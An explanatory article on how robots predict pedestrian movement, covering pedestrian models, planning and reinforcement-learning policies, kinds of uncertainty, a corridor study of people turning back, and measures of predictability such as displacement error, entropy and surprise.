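# Predictable and Unpredictable Human Behaviour in Robot Navigation

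## How a robot plans a path among walking people

Social robot navigation is the part of robotics concerned with moving robots through spaces where people walk. A delivery robot on a pavement seldom knows where the people around it are going, so it relies on a pedestrian model, which is a description of how people walk, written by engineers or learned from data. The robot's software uses this model to compute where each person is likely to be over the next few seconds. Some people move much as the model predicts, but others stop suddenly, turn back, or keep walking straight when they were predicted to step aside. A robot that plans its path around a wrong prediction can block people, frighten them or hit them.

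The first robots to plan paths among walking people worked in museums. RHINO in Bonn (1997) and MINERVA in Washington (1998) served thousands of requests for guided tours, using software that treated visitors as obstacles that did not react to the robot (Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues, *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation*, 2021).

Robots now do routine work among the public. Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026), in *Walking with Robots*, filmed two cleaning robots, one chest-high and one hip-high, that work daily in a large European airport. They also review field studies of food-delivery robots in Europe, the United States and South Korea, and of a large cleaning robot in a train station. The airport robots didn't collide with anyone, but they still caused trouble. One was sweeping by a closed gate when passengers began to disembark from a plane. It got stuck behind a luggage trolley,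 in their way, until a supervisor drove it off by hand.

### One encounter in a corridor

Suppose a robot is rolling down a corridor at 0.3 metres per second, and a woman six metres away is walking towards it at 1.2 metres per second. If both keep going as they are, they will meet in four seconds. In *Prevention and Resolution of Conflicts in Social Navigation*, Mirsky, Xiao and colleagues (2020) call this a conflict, meaning a situation that ends in a collision unless at least one party changes speed or direction.

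The robot first has to detect a person. A laser scanner or camera supplies raw measurements, and software identifies which of them come from the person. The software then tracks the person by linking each new detection to earlier ones, forming a single record of the person's position, speed and heading.

The robot then predicts where each person will walk. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) used timings that are standard in the field. Their software took the last 3.2 seconds of a person's track, in time steps of 0.4 seconds, and predicted the next 4.8 seconds, or twelve time steps. For the woman in the corridor, a straight-line forecast predicts that she will reach the robot at the tenth time step.

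To choose a movement, Stratton and colleagues used model predictive control. This method simulates many possible movements of the robot a few seconds ahead, scores each against the predicted positions of the people nearby, and carries out only the start of the chosen one. Their score was a cost with three parts:

*J* = *a*<sub>g</sub>*J*<sub>g</sub> + *a*<sub>d</sub>*J*<sub>d</sub> + *a*<sub>o</sub>*J*<sub>o</sub>

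*J*<sub>g</sub> is the squared distance to the robot's goal, *J*<sub>d</sub> penalises intrusion into people's personal space, and *J*<sub>o</sub> penalises leaving the permitted area. The weights *a* set how much each term counts. In the corridor, driving straight on gives the lowest total at first, but *J*<sub>d</sub> rises steeply as the robot and the woman's predicted position converge. Drifting towards the wall early sacrifices a little progress but avoids most of that penalty. The controller sampled 2,000 such candidate paths each time.

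The robot moves a few centimetres at most, and the cycle starts again. With the simplest predictions it ran 50 times a second. With the most demanding it ran 8 times a second, and in that interval the woman covers about 15 centimetres. Repetition forgives small mistakes, since each new forecast starts from where she really is. It helps much less when she does something sudden at close range, because the robot may no longer have room to correct its course. (Stratton and colleagues tracked their participants with a motion-capture system, so mistakes by on-board sensors played no part in their results.)

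Besides avoiding collisions, a robot has to account for personal space, comfort and perceived safety. Personal space, which enters the cost above, is the area around a person where the presence of another person or a robot tends to cause discomfort. Comfort is how at ease a person reports feeling during an encounter with the robot. Perceived safety is how safe a person believes the encounter to be, which can differ from the actual risk.

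### The main pedestrian models

The constant velocity model extends a person's latest movement in a straight line. If *h*(0) is the current position and *v* the current velocity, the position after *t* seconds is *h*(0) + *vt*. Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) found in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* that this crude model was more accurate than the neural networks of the time. On recordings of 1,950 pedestrians in five places, its predictions over 4.8 seconds were off by 0.39 metres on average, against 0.44 for the best network that also made a single forecast. In one scene they examined closely, its largest error was for a pedestrian who made a sudden, sharp turn that their earlier movement showed no sign of. Planners still use the model. For example, *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation*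 (2026) applies it to everyone walking along a straight path.

The social force model treats a pedestrian as a particle under forces. One force pulls the person towards a goal at a preferred speed, and every other person nearby exerts a push that fades exponentially with distance. For a person of mass *m*,

*m* d*v*/d*t* = *m*(*v*<sub>d</sub> − *v*)/*τ* + Σ*f*

where *v*<sub>d</sub> is the preferred velocity, *τ* sets how quickly the person returns to it, and the sum collects the pushes. If the model counts the robot as one of those neighbours, it has the woman in the corridor bending her path away as the gap closes. Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Human Motion Models in Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, also describe a later version, the headed social force model, which keeps track of the way the body faces and so limits sideways and backward movement.

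Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, or ORCA, works with velocities instead of forces. Each agent rules out every velocity that would lead to a collision within a set time, then chooses the remaining one closest to its preferred velocity. The method is reciprocal because each agent assumes the other is making the same calculation, and so does only part of the avoiding. If the robot and the woman need a metre of clearance between them, the robot might provide half and rely on her for the rest, which she won't provide if she is looking at her phone.

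The fourth approach is to train a neural network on recordings of people walking. The network takes the recent tracks of one or more people and predicts a future path, or several with probabilities. It can learn regularities that nobody programmed, but some of these are specific to the place rather than the people. Schöller and colleagues trained networks on four scenes and tested them on the fifth. In the recordings from outside a hotel, most people walked up or down the image, while in the other scenes most walked across it. A simple network trained on those other scenes had an average error of 1.59 metres at the hotel, compared with 0.27 metres for constant velocity. Newer networks are far more complex, but in the 2026 experiment by Stratton and colleagues, constant velocity still had a smaller average error at both sites than one of them, the Human Scene Transformer. The comparison is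 slightly unfair to the network, because they did not adapt it to their room, a square of 3.5 metres a side.

Forecasts also differ in whether they account for the robot's effect on people. A constant-velocity forecast does not, so the woman's predicted path is the same whatever the robot does. Mavrogiannis and colleagues trace two familiar failures to planning with forecasts that ignore this effect. In the "freezing robot problem", uncertainty about the crowd's movements grows until no route seems free of collisions, and the robot stops although people would have made room. In the "reciprocal dance", the robot's movement surprises a person, who reacts in a way the robot did not predict, and the two shuffle from side to side. The alternative is to predict people and robot together, so that the woman's predicted path depends on the robot's. But with seven agents, eight possible directions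 each and twenty time steps, there are 8<sup>140</sup> combinations, far too many to check. Joint prediction also requires some assumption about how much people will cooperate.

### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

The corridor robot predicts explicitly. Its software lists the woman's predicted positions, so an engineer can later measure the prediction error, the distance between her predicted and actual positions. Many recent robots have no such list. Instead, they run a navigation policy, a rule that turns what the robot observes into its next movement. The policy is usually a neural network, and engineers often train it by reinforcement learning, letting the robot act, rewarding good outcomes, and adjusting the network to make rewarded behaviour more common.

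In the policies that Van Der Meer and colleagues compared, the robot earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.25 for a collision, with a smaller deduction for coming within 20 centimetres of someone. Over 10,000 simulated episodes, which took about 23 hours of computing, the network learned to estimate the future reward from any arrangement of robot and people. When the robot drives, it takes the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and estimated future reward.

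Those estimates contain implicit expectations about people. If the simulated pedestrians had always swerved at the last moment, the network would have learned to rate "person straight ahead, two metres away" as a fairly good position, and the robot would keep going. The code does not explicitly predict a swerve, so there is no predicted path to compare with what the person did. Learning expectations implicitly can also produce behaviour that nobody programmed. *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reported that human-like navigation conventions emerged when a policy learned to solve a cooperative collision-avoidance problem.

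Kabir and Mysorewala (2025) compared more than 100 studies of such policies in *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* and concluded that the policies significantly improve safety and human acceptance over older methods. They also list moving from simulation to real robots as one of the field's persistent difficulties.

### Why the training crowds are simulated

A policy that learns from its collisions must collide during training, and nobody wants that to happen in a real corridor. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) explain in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* that practice with real people is expensive, safety-critical and often ethically constrained, while reinforcement learning needs enormous amounts of it. Policies are therefore usually trained among simulated people, whose movements are very often generated by the social force model or ORCA, the same models used to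 forecast crowds.

Crowd simulators leave out a lot. Mavrogiannis and colleagues point out that simulated pedestrians tend to all follow the same rule and have access to the position and movement of every neighbour. Real pedestrians may be reading their phones or in a hurry, and they differ on how close is too close. Van Der Meer and colleagues simulated pedestrians as discs with a radius of 30 centimetres. Mirsky and colleagues note that many simulations also give the robot perfect knowledge of where everyone is, which no real sensor provides.

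Researchers often deliberately make simulated pedestrians unable to see the robot. In *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026), five pedestrians moved by the headed social force model avoided one another but ignored the robot throughout training, so that avoiding them would depend entirely on the robot's policy. This is a cautious choice, but a robot trained this way gets no practice in negotiating with people, as two people in a corridor do when they settle who goes left. In *RANGER* (2026), which navigates by camera, the simulated pedestrians do not fully react to the robot, and the paper acknowledges that this may limit what the policy learns about mutual yielding and sharing space.

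Van Der Meer and colleagues trained robot navigation policies with three simulated crowd models (social force, headed social force and ORCA) and tested each policy on all three. The crowd used in training affected the robot's behaviour much more than the crowd used in testing. Policies trained with the social-force model were cautious and tended to slow down when crossing someone's path. Those trained with the headed version were faster and came closer to people. Training with ORCA produced the jerkiest movement and the least respect for personal space. The researchers suggest that ORCA crowds are too simple to train against, so the robot later struggles with more complex behaviour. All of the tests were in simulation, so they don't show which training crowd best prepares a robot for real people.

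Training a robot in a more realistic simulated crowd may not improve how it navigates among people. Jiang and colleagues found that in simulated motorway driving and in handing over objects, the models that best matched human data were not consistently the best to train against. They did not test whether this also holds for walking.

### One model, different people

The experiment by Stratton and colleagues shows that a model's accuracy can depend heavily on who is walking. They ran the same study in Michigan and Toulouse, with 40 participants at each site assembling towers of blocks while a robot crossed the room. One of their predictors, CoHAN, assumes that people and the robot share the work of avoiding each other. Its average error in Toulouse was 0.95 metres, almost as low as that of predicting constant velocity. In Michigan it was 1.51 metres, worse than the 1.44 metres they got by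 predicting that everybody would stand still.

Stratton and colleagues measured how much the movements of robots and people each helped to avert a coming collision at two sites, one in Toulouse and one in Michigan. At both sites the robot contributed more than the people did. People in Toulouse contributed a little, while the average contribution in Michigan was slightly negative, meaning that people there tended to move further into the robot's way. The researchers suspect that the robots' size was partly responsible, since the Michigan robot weighed 24.5 kilograms and the Toulouse robot 226.8, and a small robot is easier to ignore. They could not separate the effect of size from other differences between the sites, such as culture and the participants' age.

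The constant-velocity model, by contrast, works for a person who ignores the robot and walks straight on, but not for one who steps aside. A network trained on commuters may do badly with children, and a policy trained among discs that don't react to the robot has no training examples of someone who stops to let it pass. Every pedestrian model fits some people better than others, and the robot has only a few seconds of watching the woman in the corridor walk to tell which kind of pedestrian she is.

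## What it means to call a person unpredictable

Suppose a woman walking down a corridor stops three metres from a robot, turns round and walks back. An engineer watching the recording might call her unpredictable, and could mean any of three things. The turn may have been random, so that nobody could have forecast it, however much they knew about her or the corridor. It may have been unlikely under the robot's pedestrian model. Or it may be something that people rarely do in corridors.

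These claims need different evidence. The model and the recording are enough to show that her turn was unlikely under the model. To show that it was unusual, the engineer needs recordings of many other people in similar places. Showing that it was random is much harder, because she may have had a reason that no sensor picked up, such as a text message.

Robotics papers often use "unpredictable" loosely. *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance* (2026), about a robot that follows one person through a crowd, reports that its policy was most likely to fail among dense, fast crowds and "unpredictable pedestrian behaviors". Its examples of such behaviors are sudden turns and people moving closely together in groups. Friends walking side by side are neither random nor unusual, but the policy coped badly with them.

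Pohland, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation*, call a pedestrian unpredictable when their observed motion departs markedly from the robot's model, whatever the reason. This is the most useful definition for a robot because the robot plans with that model. The same person can therefore be unpredictable to one robot and predictable to another. For example, Pohland and colleagues' software gave high unpredictability scores to simulated people who walked straight through a crowd without avoiding anyone, but these are the people a constant-velocity model predicts best.

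### Four cases

The three meanings come apart in quite ordinary situations.

| Case | Random in itself? | Unlikely under the robot's model? | Unusual among people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reaches a fork that people leave equally often by either branch | Possibly | No, if the model includes both branches | No |
| A person zigzags in a regular rhythm | No | Yes, under constant velocity | Yes |
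| A person walks round a spill that the robot cannot detect | No | Yes | No |
| A person stands still in front of a robot trained only on moving people | No | Yes | No |

At the fork, a model without further information can do no better than give each branch a probability of one half. A robot that has to choose one branch will be wrong half the time, even though nobody who passes does anything odd. The model's uncertainty before the person moves (its entropy) is as high as two options allow, but neither choice is very surprising afterwards.

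Real forks are rarely so even. Gabbana, Toschi and colleagues (2022), in *Fluctuations in pedestrian dynamics routing choices*, tracked about 100,000 people at a light festival in Eindhoven as they passed a large pillar, with a nearly straight path on one side and a slightly longer, curved one on the other. When fewer than ten people were in the area, about 95% took the straight path. Above that number, people regularly used the longer path too, but even with twenty present, all of them were on the straight path about a tenth of the time.

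Suppose a man drifts left and right as he walks, moving sideways at half a metre per second and reversing direction every two seconds. Few people walk like this. His motion is erratic in the sense that it changes direction often, but it is not random. A constant-velocity forecast made just before one of his turns will be a metre out one second after it. A model that allows for repeating patterns could predict the next turn closely from two or three swings.

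In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three set-ups. In one set-up, the walkers had to avoid a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's data about the room. The robot's model assumed that people take the most direct route to their goal, so it gave the detour a low probability, although almost anyone who saw the spill would have gone round it.

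Standing still is one of the most common things people do, and the constant-velocity model handles it easily. But a policy trained in a simulator where everybody is always walking has no examples of it, so its output for a person reading a noticeboard is an extrapolation.

That doesn't necessarily make the person reading the noticeboard dangerous to approach. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) took policies trained among ORCA pedestrians and tested them among pedestrians who followed the social force model. Every policy did better than it had among ORCA pedestrians. When a fifth of the pedestrians instead rushed at up to 2 metres per second, every policy did worse. A distribution shift, meaning a difference between the behaviour in training and the behaviour in use, can make the robot's task easier or harder.

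### Uncertainty that more data would remove

The spill and the noticeboard have the same answers in the table, but they need different remedies because different things would improve the robot's prediction in each case.

Statisticians call uncertainty aleatoric if it comes from chance and no further information would remove it, and epistemic if it comes from a lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference by comparing uncertainty about whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails with uncertainty about whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may give each answer a probability of one half in both cases, but they can remove only the uncertainty about the word, by looking it up in a dictionary.

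The even fork resembles the coin, at least for a robot that knows only where people are and how fast they are moving. With more information, the robot may be able to predict which way a person will go better than chance. At the Eindhoven pillar, counting the people nearby already improves the forecast, and knowing each person's destination might improve it further. Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue more generally that the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the setting. Adding a new measurement to the data can show that what looked like pure chance was ignorance.

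The zigzag is a case of ignorance, but the engineer has to replace the constant-velocity model to reduce it. More recordings would not help, because that model does not learn from them. Hüllermeier and Waegeman separate uncertainty about which type of model to use from uncertainty about which version of that type is best, and data mostly help with choosing the version. Researchers disagree about whether to call an error like this reducible. *Position* (2025), a paper on what "uncertainty" means in machine learning, describes one school that calls an error irreducible if no model of the chosen type can remove it, and another that calls it reducible because a better type could.

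In the spill example, the robot lacks a measurement. If the engineer collected another thousand tracks of people's positions, the robot might learn that people swerve at that spot on some days and go straight on others, which would look like chance. Data from a camera that could detect liquid on the floor would account for nearly all of this variation. *Diffusion^2* (2025), which presents a method for predicting people's paths, treats human behaviour as inherently random and groups that randomness with sensor noise as something that additional training data cannot reduce. The spill is a reason to be wary of this view. More data of the same kind often can't reduce the apparent randomness, but some of what looks random in a set of tracks has causes that the sensors did not record.

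Designers who have recorded only walkers need other data to predict what a standing person will do. An abstract problem in Young (2026), *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, can be adapted to show why. Suppose that standing people either all step aside when a robot comes close or all stay put, and that the two possibilities are equally likely. If walkers behave the same way in both cases, recordings of them carry no information about which is true. A million more would leave the odds at fifty-fifty, while a single recording of a standing person as a robot comes close would show which is true. Young proves that this kind of uncertainty falls outside the usual division between chance and uncertainty that more of the same data can remove.

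Young also works out how many recordings designers need when the missing kind of data turns up occasionally. If it makes up a share *η* of new recordings, the number grows roughly as 1/*η*. So if one recording in 10,000 includes a person standing still, the designers need something like 10,000 recordings before they can expect to learn much about people who stand still.

Engineers would like the robot to work out by itself which kind of uncertainty it faces. A common method is to train several networks separately, so that each predicts an average position and a variance around it. *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025) does this for pedestrians and splits the total as follows:

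total variance = average of the networks' variances + variance of the networks' averages

The method treats the first term as chance and the second, the disagreement between networks, as ignorance. Young shows that disagreement can be a very poor measure of ignorance. He trained groups of eight small networks on a problem in which the true amount of ignorance was fixed at 0.37. The estimate from their disagreement was 0.23 early in training and 0.00035 by the end, because all the networks had converged on the same hedged answer. These were artificial problems without pedestrians, so they don't show how often this happens in robot navigation. But a robot could plausibly have eight networks that agree about the person at the noticeboard even though none of them has learned anything about standing people. *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction* (2025) also notes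 that the two estimates tend to rise and fall together in practice. This makes it hard to tell from them whether the uncertainty comes from chance or ignorance.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers should drop the two-way division and start from the decision the prediction is meant to inform. That seems right for robots. An engineer can fix the zigzag with a different model, the spill with a better sensor and the noticeboard with different training data. When a person at a fork is equally likely to go either way, there may be nothing to fix, and the robot has to leave room on both sides.

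### Why "irrational" is the wrong word

In many pedestrian models, a person usually picks the action that best serves a goal but occasionally picks a worse one. A number traditionally called the rationality coefficient sets how often the worse choices occur. When somebody's movements fit the model badly, the best-fitting coefficient is low, but this does not necessarily mean that the person is behaving irrationally.

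In one set-up of the experiment by Fisac and colleagues, people walked to two places that the robot's model listed as possible goals, then back to their starting point, which was not on the list. On the last leg the walker "appears irrational to the robot", although she was only returning to where she had started. Such a model would also miss other sensible behaviour, such as looking for a mislaid object or pacing during a phone call. Fisac and colleagues therefore reinterpret the model's rationality coefficient as model confidence, the robot's running estimate of how well its pedestrian model explains a particular person.

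It can also be wrong to call careless behaviour unpredictable. If a man walks straight into a robot because he is looking at his phone, a constant-velocity model predicts his path almost perfectly until the collision.

### A year of recordings from a corridor in Eindhoven

Laboratory studies are a poor guide to how often people do something as abrupt as turning round, because participants told to cross a room will cross it. Corbetta, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Fluctuations around mean walking behaviours in diluted pedestrian flows*, studied people in a real building instead. They mounted a Microsoft Kinect, a cheap depth sensor made for video games, four metres above a landing at Eindhoven University of Technology. Staircases at either end lead to a canteen on the ground floor and a dining area on the first. The landing had no pictures or windows to distract anyone.

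The sensor covered an area 2.3 metres long and 1.2 metres wide. It recorded 15 times a second, day and night, and the researchers collected 109 complete working days of data between October 2013 and October 2014. Their software found each person's head in the depth images and linked the head's positions into a track, typically accurate to within a centimetre. They kept only the tracks of people who had the landing almost to themselves, which left 72,376. Most people crossed in a little over two seconds, but a few stopped or turned back.

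To describe the motion along the corridor, Corbetta and colleagues used a stochastic model, meaning an equation with a random term:

d*u*/d*t* = −4*αu*(*u*² − *u*<sub>p</sub>²) + *σξ*

Here *u* is the person's velocity along the corridor, positive in the original direction and negative after a reversal. The preferred speed *u*<sub>p</sub> is about 1 metre per second, *α* sets how strongly people return to it, and *ξ* is a stream of small random pushes of strength *σ*. Without the pushes, anybody moving forwards settles at +*u*<sub>p</sub> and anybody moving backwards at −*u*<sub>p</sub>. The velocity behaves like a ball in a landscape with two valleys, separated by a hill at zero speed. The pushes usually move the ball around the bottom of its valley, producing the ordinary variation in walking speed. Rarely, enough pushes go the same way to carry the ball over the hill, and the simulated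 pedestrian turns round.

The model has no separate mechanism for changing one's mind. When the researchers simulated as many walks as they had recorded, the simulated reversals were spaced much like the real ones. They concluded that random perturbations can account for how often people turn back.

Part of that agreement comes from how the model was fitted. Corbetta and colleagues set the height of the hill, relative to the strength of the pushes, from the recorded distribution of velocities, which includes the people who slowed down, stopped and reversed. They say this choice makes the probability of a reversal the same in the model and the data. The side-to-side sway of people's walking is better evidence, because they fitted it separately and got nearly the same value for the strength of the pushes.

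The study doesn't show that any particular reversal was inherently random. In a follow-up, *Path-integral representation of diluted pedestrian dynamics*, Corbetta and Toschi (2018) suggest a phone call or a change of thoughts as likely causes. Yet in their equation a reversal builds up gradually from many small pushes, whereas a phone call is a single event. The random term is best read as standing in for causes that an overhead depth sensor cannot record. A robot can use it to estimate roughly how many people will turn round, but it is of little help in predicting which ones. Even a model that gets the rate exactly right still gives each reversal a low probability.

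### Two rates for the same reversals

Corbetta and colleagues give two conflicting rates for sudden reversals. In the text, they put the rate at about one pedestrian in a thousand. But when they counted the people who passed between one reversal and the next and fitted a curve to those counts, the average was about 450. In 72,376 tracks, the first rate would mean about 72 reversals and the second about 161, a difference too large to be due to chance.

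The paper doesn't explain the difference. "About a thousand" may be a loose order of magnitude, or it may refer to all the people recorded and not only those walking alone. Corbetta and Toschi kept the figure of 450 and used the equation to calculate that a simulated walker reverses about once per 1,000 seconds of walking. Since a simulated walker takes about 1.8 seconds to cross, that gives one reversal per 555 people. This is closer to 450 than to 1,000, but it relies on the same fitted model, so it isn't an independent count. It is safest to say that between one and a little over two people in a thousand turned round on this landing.

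### How far the result generalises

The rate was measured on a stretch of floor that people cross in about two seconds. If the same rate of one reversal per 1,000 seconds of walking held in a corridor that takes 30 seconds to walk, about 3% of people would turn round there. The study has no data on longer corridors, and Corbetta and colleagues list the effect of a longer corridor among their open questions. They also expect the presence of other people to change the rate.

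The equation describes people who stop poorly. It treats zero speed as unstable, so nobody stands still for long. In the recordings, zero speed was weakly stable, and people who slowed to below about 0.2 metres per second tended to come to a halt, perhaps to take a call. The researchers deliberately left this out because they were interested in reversals. A robot using the equation would underestimate how often people stand still.

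The model also assumes a single preferred path, which is reasonable in a space 1.2 metres wide. Corbetta and colleagues point out that an obstacle could create two preferred paths, and a wide corridor could create any number. Later work supports this. *Stochastic fluctuations of diluted pedestrian dynamics along curved paths* (2023) found that a similar model reproduced variations in walking velocity well on a curved route in Amsterdam South station, but not sideways deviations of more than 10 centimetres. Pouw, van der Vleuten and colleagues, including Corbetta and Toschi, write in *Data-driven physics-based modeling of pedestrian dynamics* (2024) that the corridor assumptions "unavoidably fail" in realistic spaces. Their replacement model separates the smooth route a person intends to take from the quick fluctuations around it, and learns the forces from recorded tracks. It captured the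 fluctuations in five settings, including a railway platform. This suggests that the general approach, though not the numbers from the landing, applies to other places.

There was also no robot on the landing, so the rates measure how often people turn round when nothing is in their way. Someone who meets a 227-kilogram robot in a corridor has an extra reason to turn round.

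## Measuring predictability in recorded walking

A person is unpredictable only relative to some pedestrian model, so a recording alone can't show how predictable they are. Researchers usually give a model the first part of a recorded track and compare its forecast with what the person did next. They can score this comparison in several ways, and the same person can look predictable on one score and very unpredictable on another.

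### Displacement errors

The commonest score is the average displacement error, which is the prediction error averaged over the length of a forecast. If a person was at *p*<sub>t</sub> at time step *t*, and the forecast put them at *q*<sub>t</sub>, then over *T* steps

average displacement error = (1/*T*) Σ |*q*<sub>t</sub> − *p*<sub>t</sub>|

The final displacement error is the distance at the last step only. Both are in metres.

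These errors depend on the predictor as much as on the person. Suppose a man walking at 1.2 metres per second stops just as the forecast begins. A constant-velocity forecast moves 0.48 metres further from him at each of the usual twelve time steps of 0.4 seconds, so its average error is 3.12 metres and its final error is 5.76 metres. A forecast that everyone will stand still has no error for him but is wrong about everyone who keeps walking.

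*From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa, 2023) shows the same dependence in an experiment with real people. Volunteers crossed a small laboratory space at the same time as a robot. Some walked naturally, some walked straight ahead without trying to avoid a collision, and some crossed and then quickly went back. Predictions that assumed constant velocity had average errors of 0.39, 0.33 and 0.46 metres respectively, so the people who walked straight ahead were the easiest to predict.

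Published errors can also be misleadingly low when a predictor offers several possible paths. Researchers commonly draw 20 forecasts for each person and count only the one closest to the path the person took. A robot can't do this, because the closest forecast can be identified only after the person has moved. Schöller and colleagues measured the effect of this scoring by adding random changes of direction to constant-velocity forecasts. Keeping the best of 20 cut the average error from 0.39 to 0.28 metres, although the random changes added no information about how people walk.

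The effect can be much larger. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) reports that one learned predictor had an average error of 0.35 metres on a standard scene when only the best of its 20 forecasts counted, and 1.47 metres when all 20 did. *On Improving Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with CVAE* (2026) still counts only the best forecast so that its results are comparable with earlier ones, while acknowledging that this favours predictors that make many guesses.

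### Conditional entropy

Amirian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *OpenTraj*, wanted to measure how hard a set of recordings is to predict without relying on any particular predictor. They used conditional entropy, which is high when people who have just moved in the same way go on to do different things. After smoothing the tracks, they cut them into segments of 4.8 seconds. For an observed stretch of walking *X* and its continuation *X*<sub>+</sub>, the conditional entropy is

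*H*(*X*) = −E[log *p*(*X*<sub>+</sub> | *X*)]

where *p* is the probability density of a continuation and E is an average over the possible continuations.

The difficulty is estimating *p*, because no two people walk exactly the same path. Amirian and colleagues used kernel density estimation, which replaces each recorded track with a small cloud of similar tracks and adds the clouds together:

*p*(*X*<sub>+</sub> | *X*) ≈ Σ *w*<sub>l</sub> *K*(*X*<sub>+</sub>, *X*<sub>+</sub><sup>l</sup>)

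The sum runs over all the recorded tracks *l*. The kernel *K* is proportional to exp(−*d*²/2*h*²), where *d* is the distance between two tracks and *h* is 0.5 metres. The weight *w*<sub>l</sub> is larger the more closely track *l* matches the observed stretch. A track half a metre away counts 61% as much as an identical one, and a track 1.5 metres away about 1%. The software then draws 30 continuations from this weighted mixture and averages −log *p* over them. The result is low if the people who started out alike ended up in the same place, and high if they spread out.

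Most of the datasets covered a similar range of entropies. They seemed to differ mainly in their proportions of very easy and very hard segments.

This method has a serious weakness when somebody does something nobody else in the recordings did. The formula as written includes the person's own track in the sum. If a woman takes a route across a square that no one else took, her own track gets nearly all the weight and the only known continuation is hers. Her entropy is then about as low as it can be, even though other people's tracks would not have helped predict her movements.

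The method also depends on modelling choices. The value of *h* affects the result, so entropies are comparable only if researchers computed them with the same settings. Amirian and colleagues also dropped every segment in which the person covered less than a metre, which removed 34% of the segments from a scene outside a hotel and 59% from one scene on a university campus. The entropies therefore leave out people who stand still, and the smoothing may have made some sudden stops look more gradual.

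*OpenTraj* also includes simpler indicators, such as speed, acceleration, crowd density and how close people came to colliding. Another is path efficiency, the straight-line distance between the ends of a segment divided by the length of the path walked. A straight walk scores 1, and nearly all the segments scored above 0.9.

A path can bend sharply and still have a high path efficiency. A man who turns by 50 degrees halfway through a segment scores about 0.9, but at 1.2 metres per second he ends up 2.4 metres from where a straight-line forecast would place him. Path efficiency also ignores speed, so someone who stops halfway along a straight line scores a perfect 1. Indicators like these are mainly useful for finding erratic motion.

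### Surprise

Unlike entropy, surprise depends on what the person then did. It comes from the probability *P*(*x*) that the model gave to that movement:

surprise = −log<sub>2</sub> *P*(*x*)

With a base-2 logarithm, surprise is measured in bits, and halving an outcome's probability adds one bit. Entropy is the average surprise over possible outcomes, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns them.

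At an even fork, the entropy is 1 bit, and whichever way the person goes carries 1 bit of surprise. Now take a corridor where one person in 450 turns back, the rate that Corbetta and colleagues found between successive reversals. The entropy is

(1/450) log<sub>2</sub> 450 + (449/450) log<sub>2</sub> (450/449) ≈ 0.02 bits

Someone who keeps walking carries 0.003 bits of surprise, and someone who turns back carries 8.8.

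The fork is therefore over 40 times as uncertain as the corridor, but the most surprising event happens in the corridor. A robot that slowed down only when its model was uncertain would slow down at the fork, where it had allowed for both choices, but drive at full speed towards the person about to turn round in the corridor. The robot can prepare for uncertainty, but it can detect an unexpected action only once the person has started it.

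A surprise value is only as accurate as the model's probabilities. If the true rate of reversals were one in 1,000, a reversal would have a surprise of 10 bits instead of 8.8, which makes little practical difference. But a network trained without any reversals might assign one a probability of one in a billion, which gives a surprise of 30 bits. If it assigned a probability of zero, the surprise would be infinite.

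A further problem is that real forecasts usually cover continuous positions instead of a few options. Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023) worked on this at the driverless-car company Waymo, in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*. To calculate surprise from such a forecast, an engineer has to divide the ground into squares and find the probability of each. Halving the sides of the squares cuts each probability to roughly a quarter, which adds about 2 bits of surprise to the same movement. The researchers also objected that even the most likely outcome gets a positive surprise score.

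Their alternative, residual information, compares what happened with the most likely outcome:

residual information = log<sub>2</sub> (*P*<sub>max</sub> / *P*(*x*))

The most likely outcome now scores zero, and the size of the squares cancels out as they become small. Unlike displacement error, the measure also depends on how confident the forecast was. Suppose a person ends up a metre from the centre of a bell-shaped forecast. The residual information is 0.7 bits if the forecast had a standard deviation of 1 metre in each direction, and 18 bits if it had one of 20 centimetres. But a model that rates every outcome as equally likely always scores zero, so a low score doesn't show that a model is good.

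The other two measures in the study compare an older forecast with a newer one for the same future moment. Bayesian surprise measures how far the forecast has shifted:

Bayesian surprise = ∫ *P*<sub>new</sub>(*x*) log<sub>2</sub> (*P*<sub>new</sub>(*x*) / *P*<sub>old</sub>(*x*)) d*x*

It rises even when new observations only confirm outcomes that were already likely under the model, because the forecast becomes narrower. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues therefore proposed a measure called antithesis, which uses the same integral but includes only outcomes that were unusually unlikely under the old forecast and are more likely under the new one.

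Here are all the measures for the fork and the corridor, in bits, assuming that the new observation settles what the person is doing.

| Measure | Fork, either branch | Corridor, keeps walking | Corridor, turns back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy beforehand | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Surprise | 1 | 0.003 | 8.8 |
| Residual information | 0 | 0 | 8.8 |
| Bayesian surprise | 1 | 0.003 | 8.8 |
| Antithesis | 0 | 0 | 8.8 |

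All four measures of surprise detect the reversal, but in practice their timing can differ. When someone brakes hard, a large change appears in their predicted position before it appears in their current position, so comparing two forecasts can reveal the change sooner.

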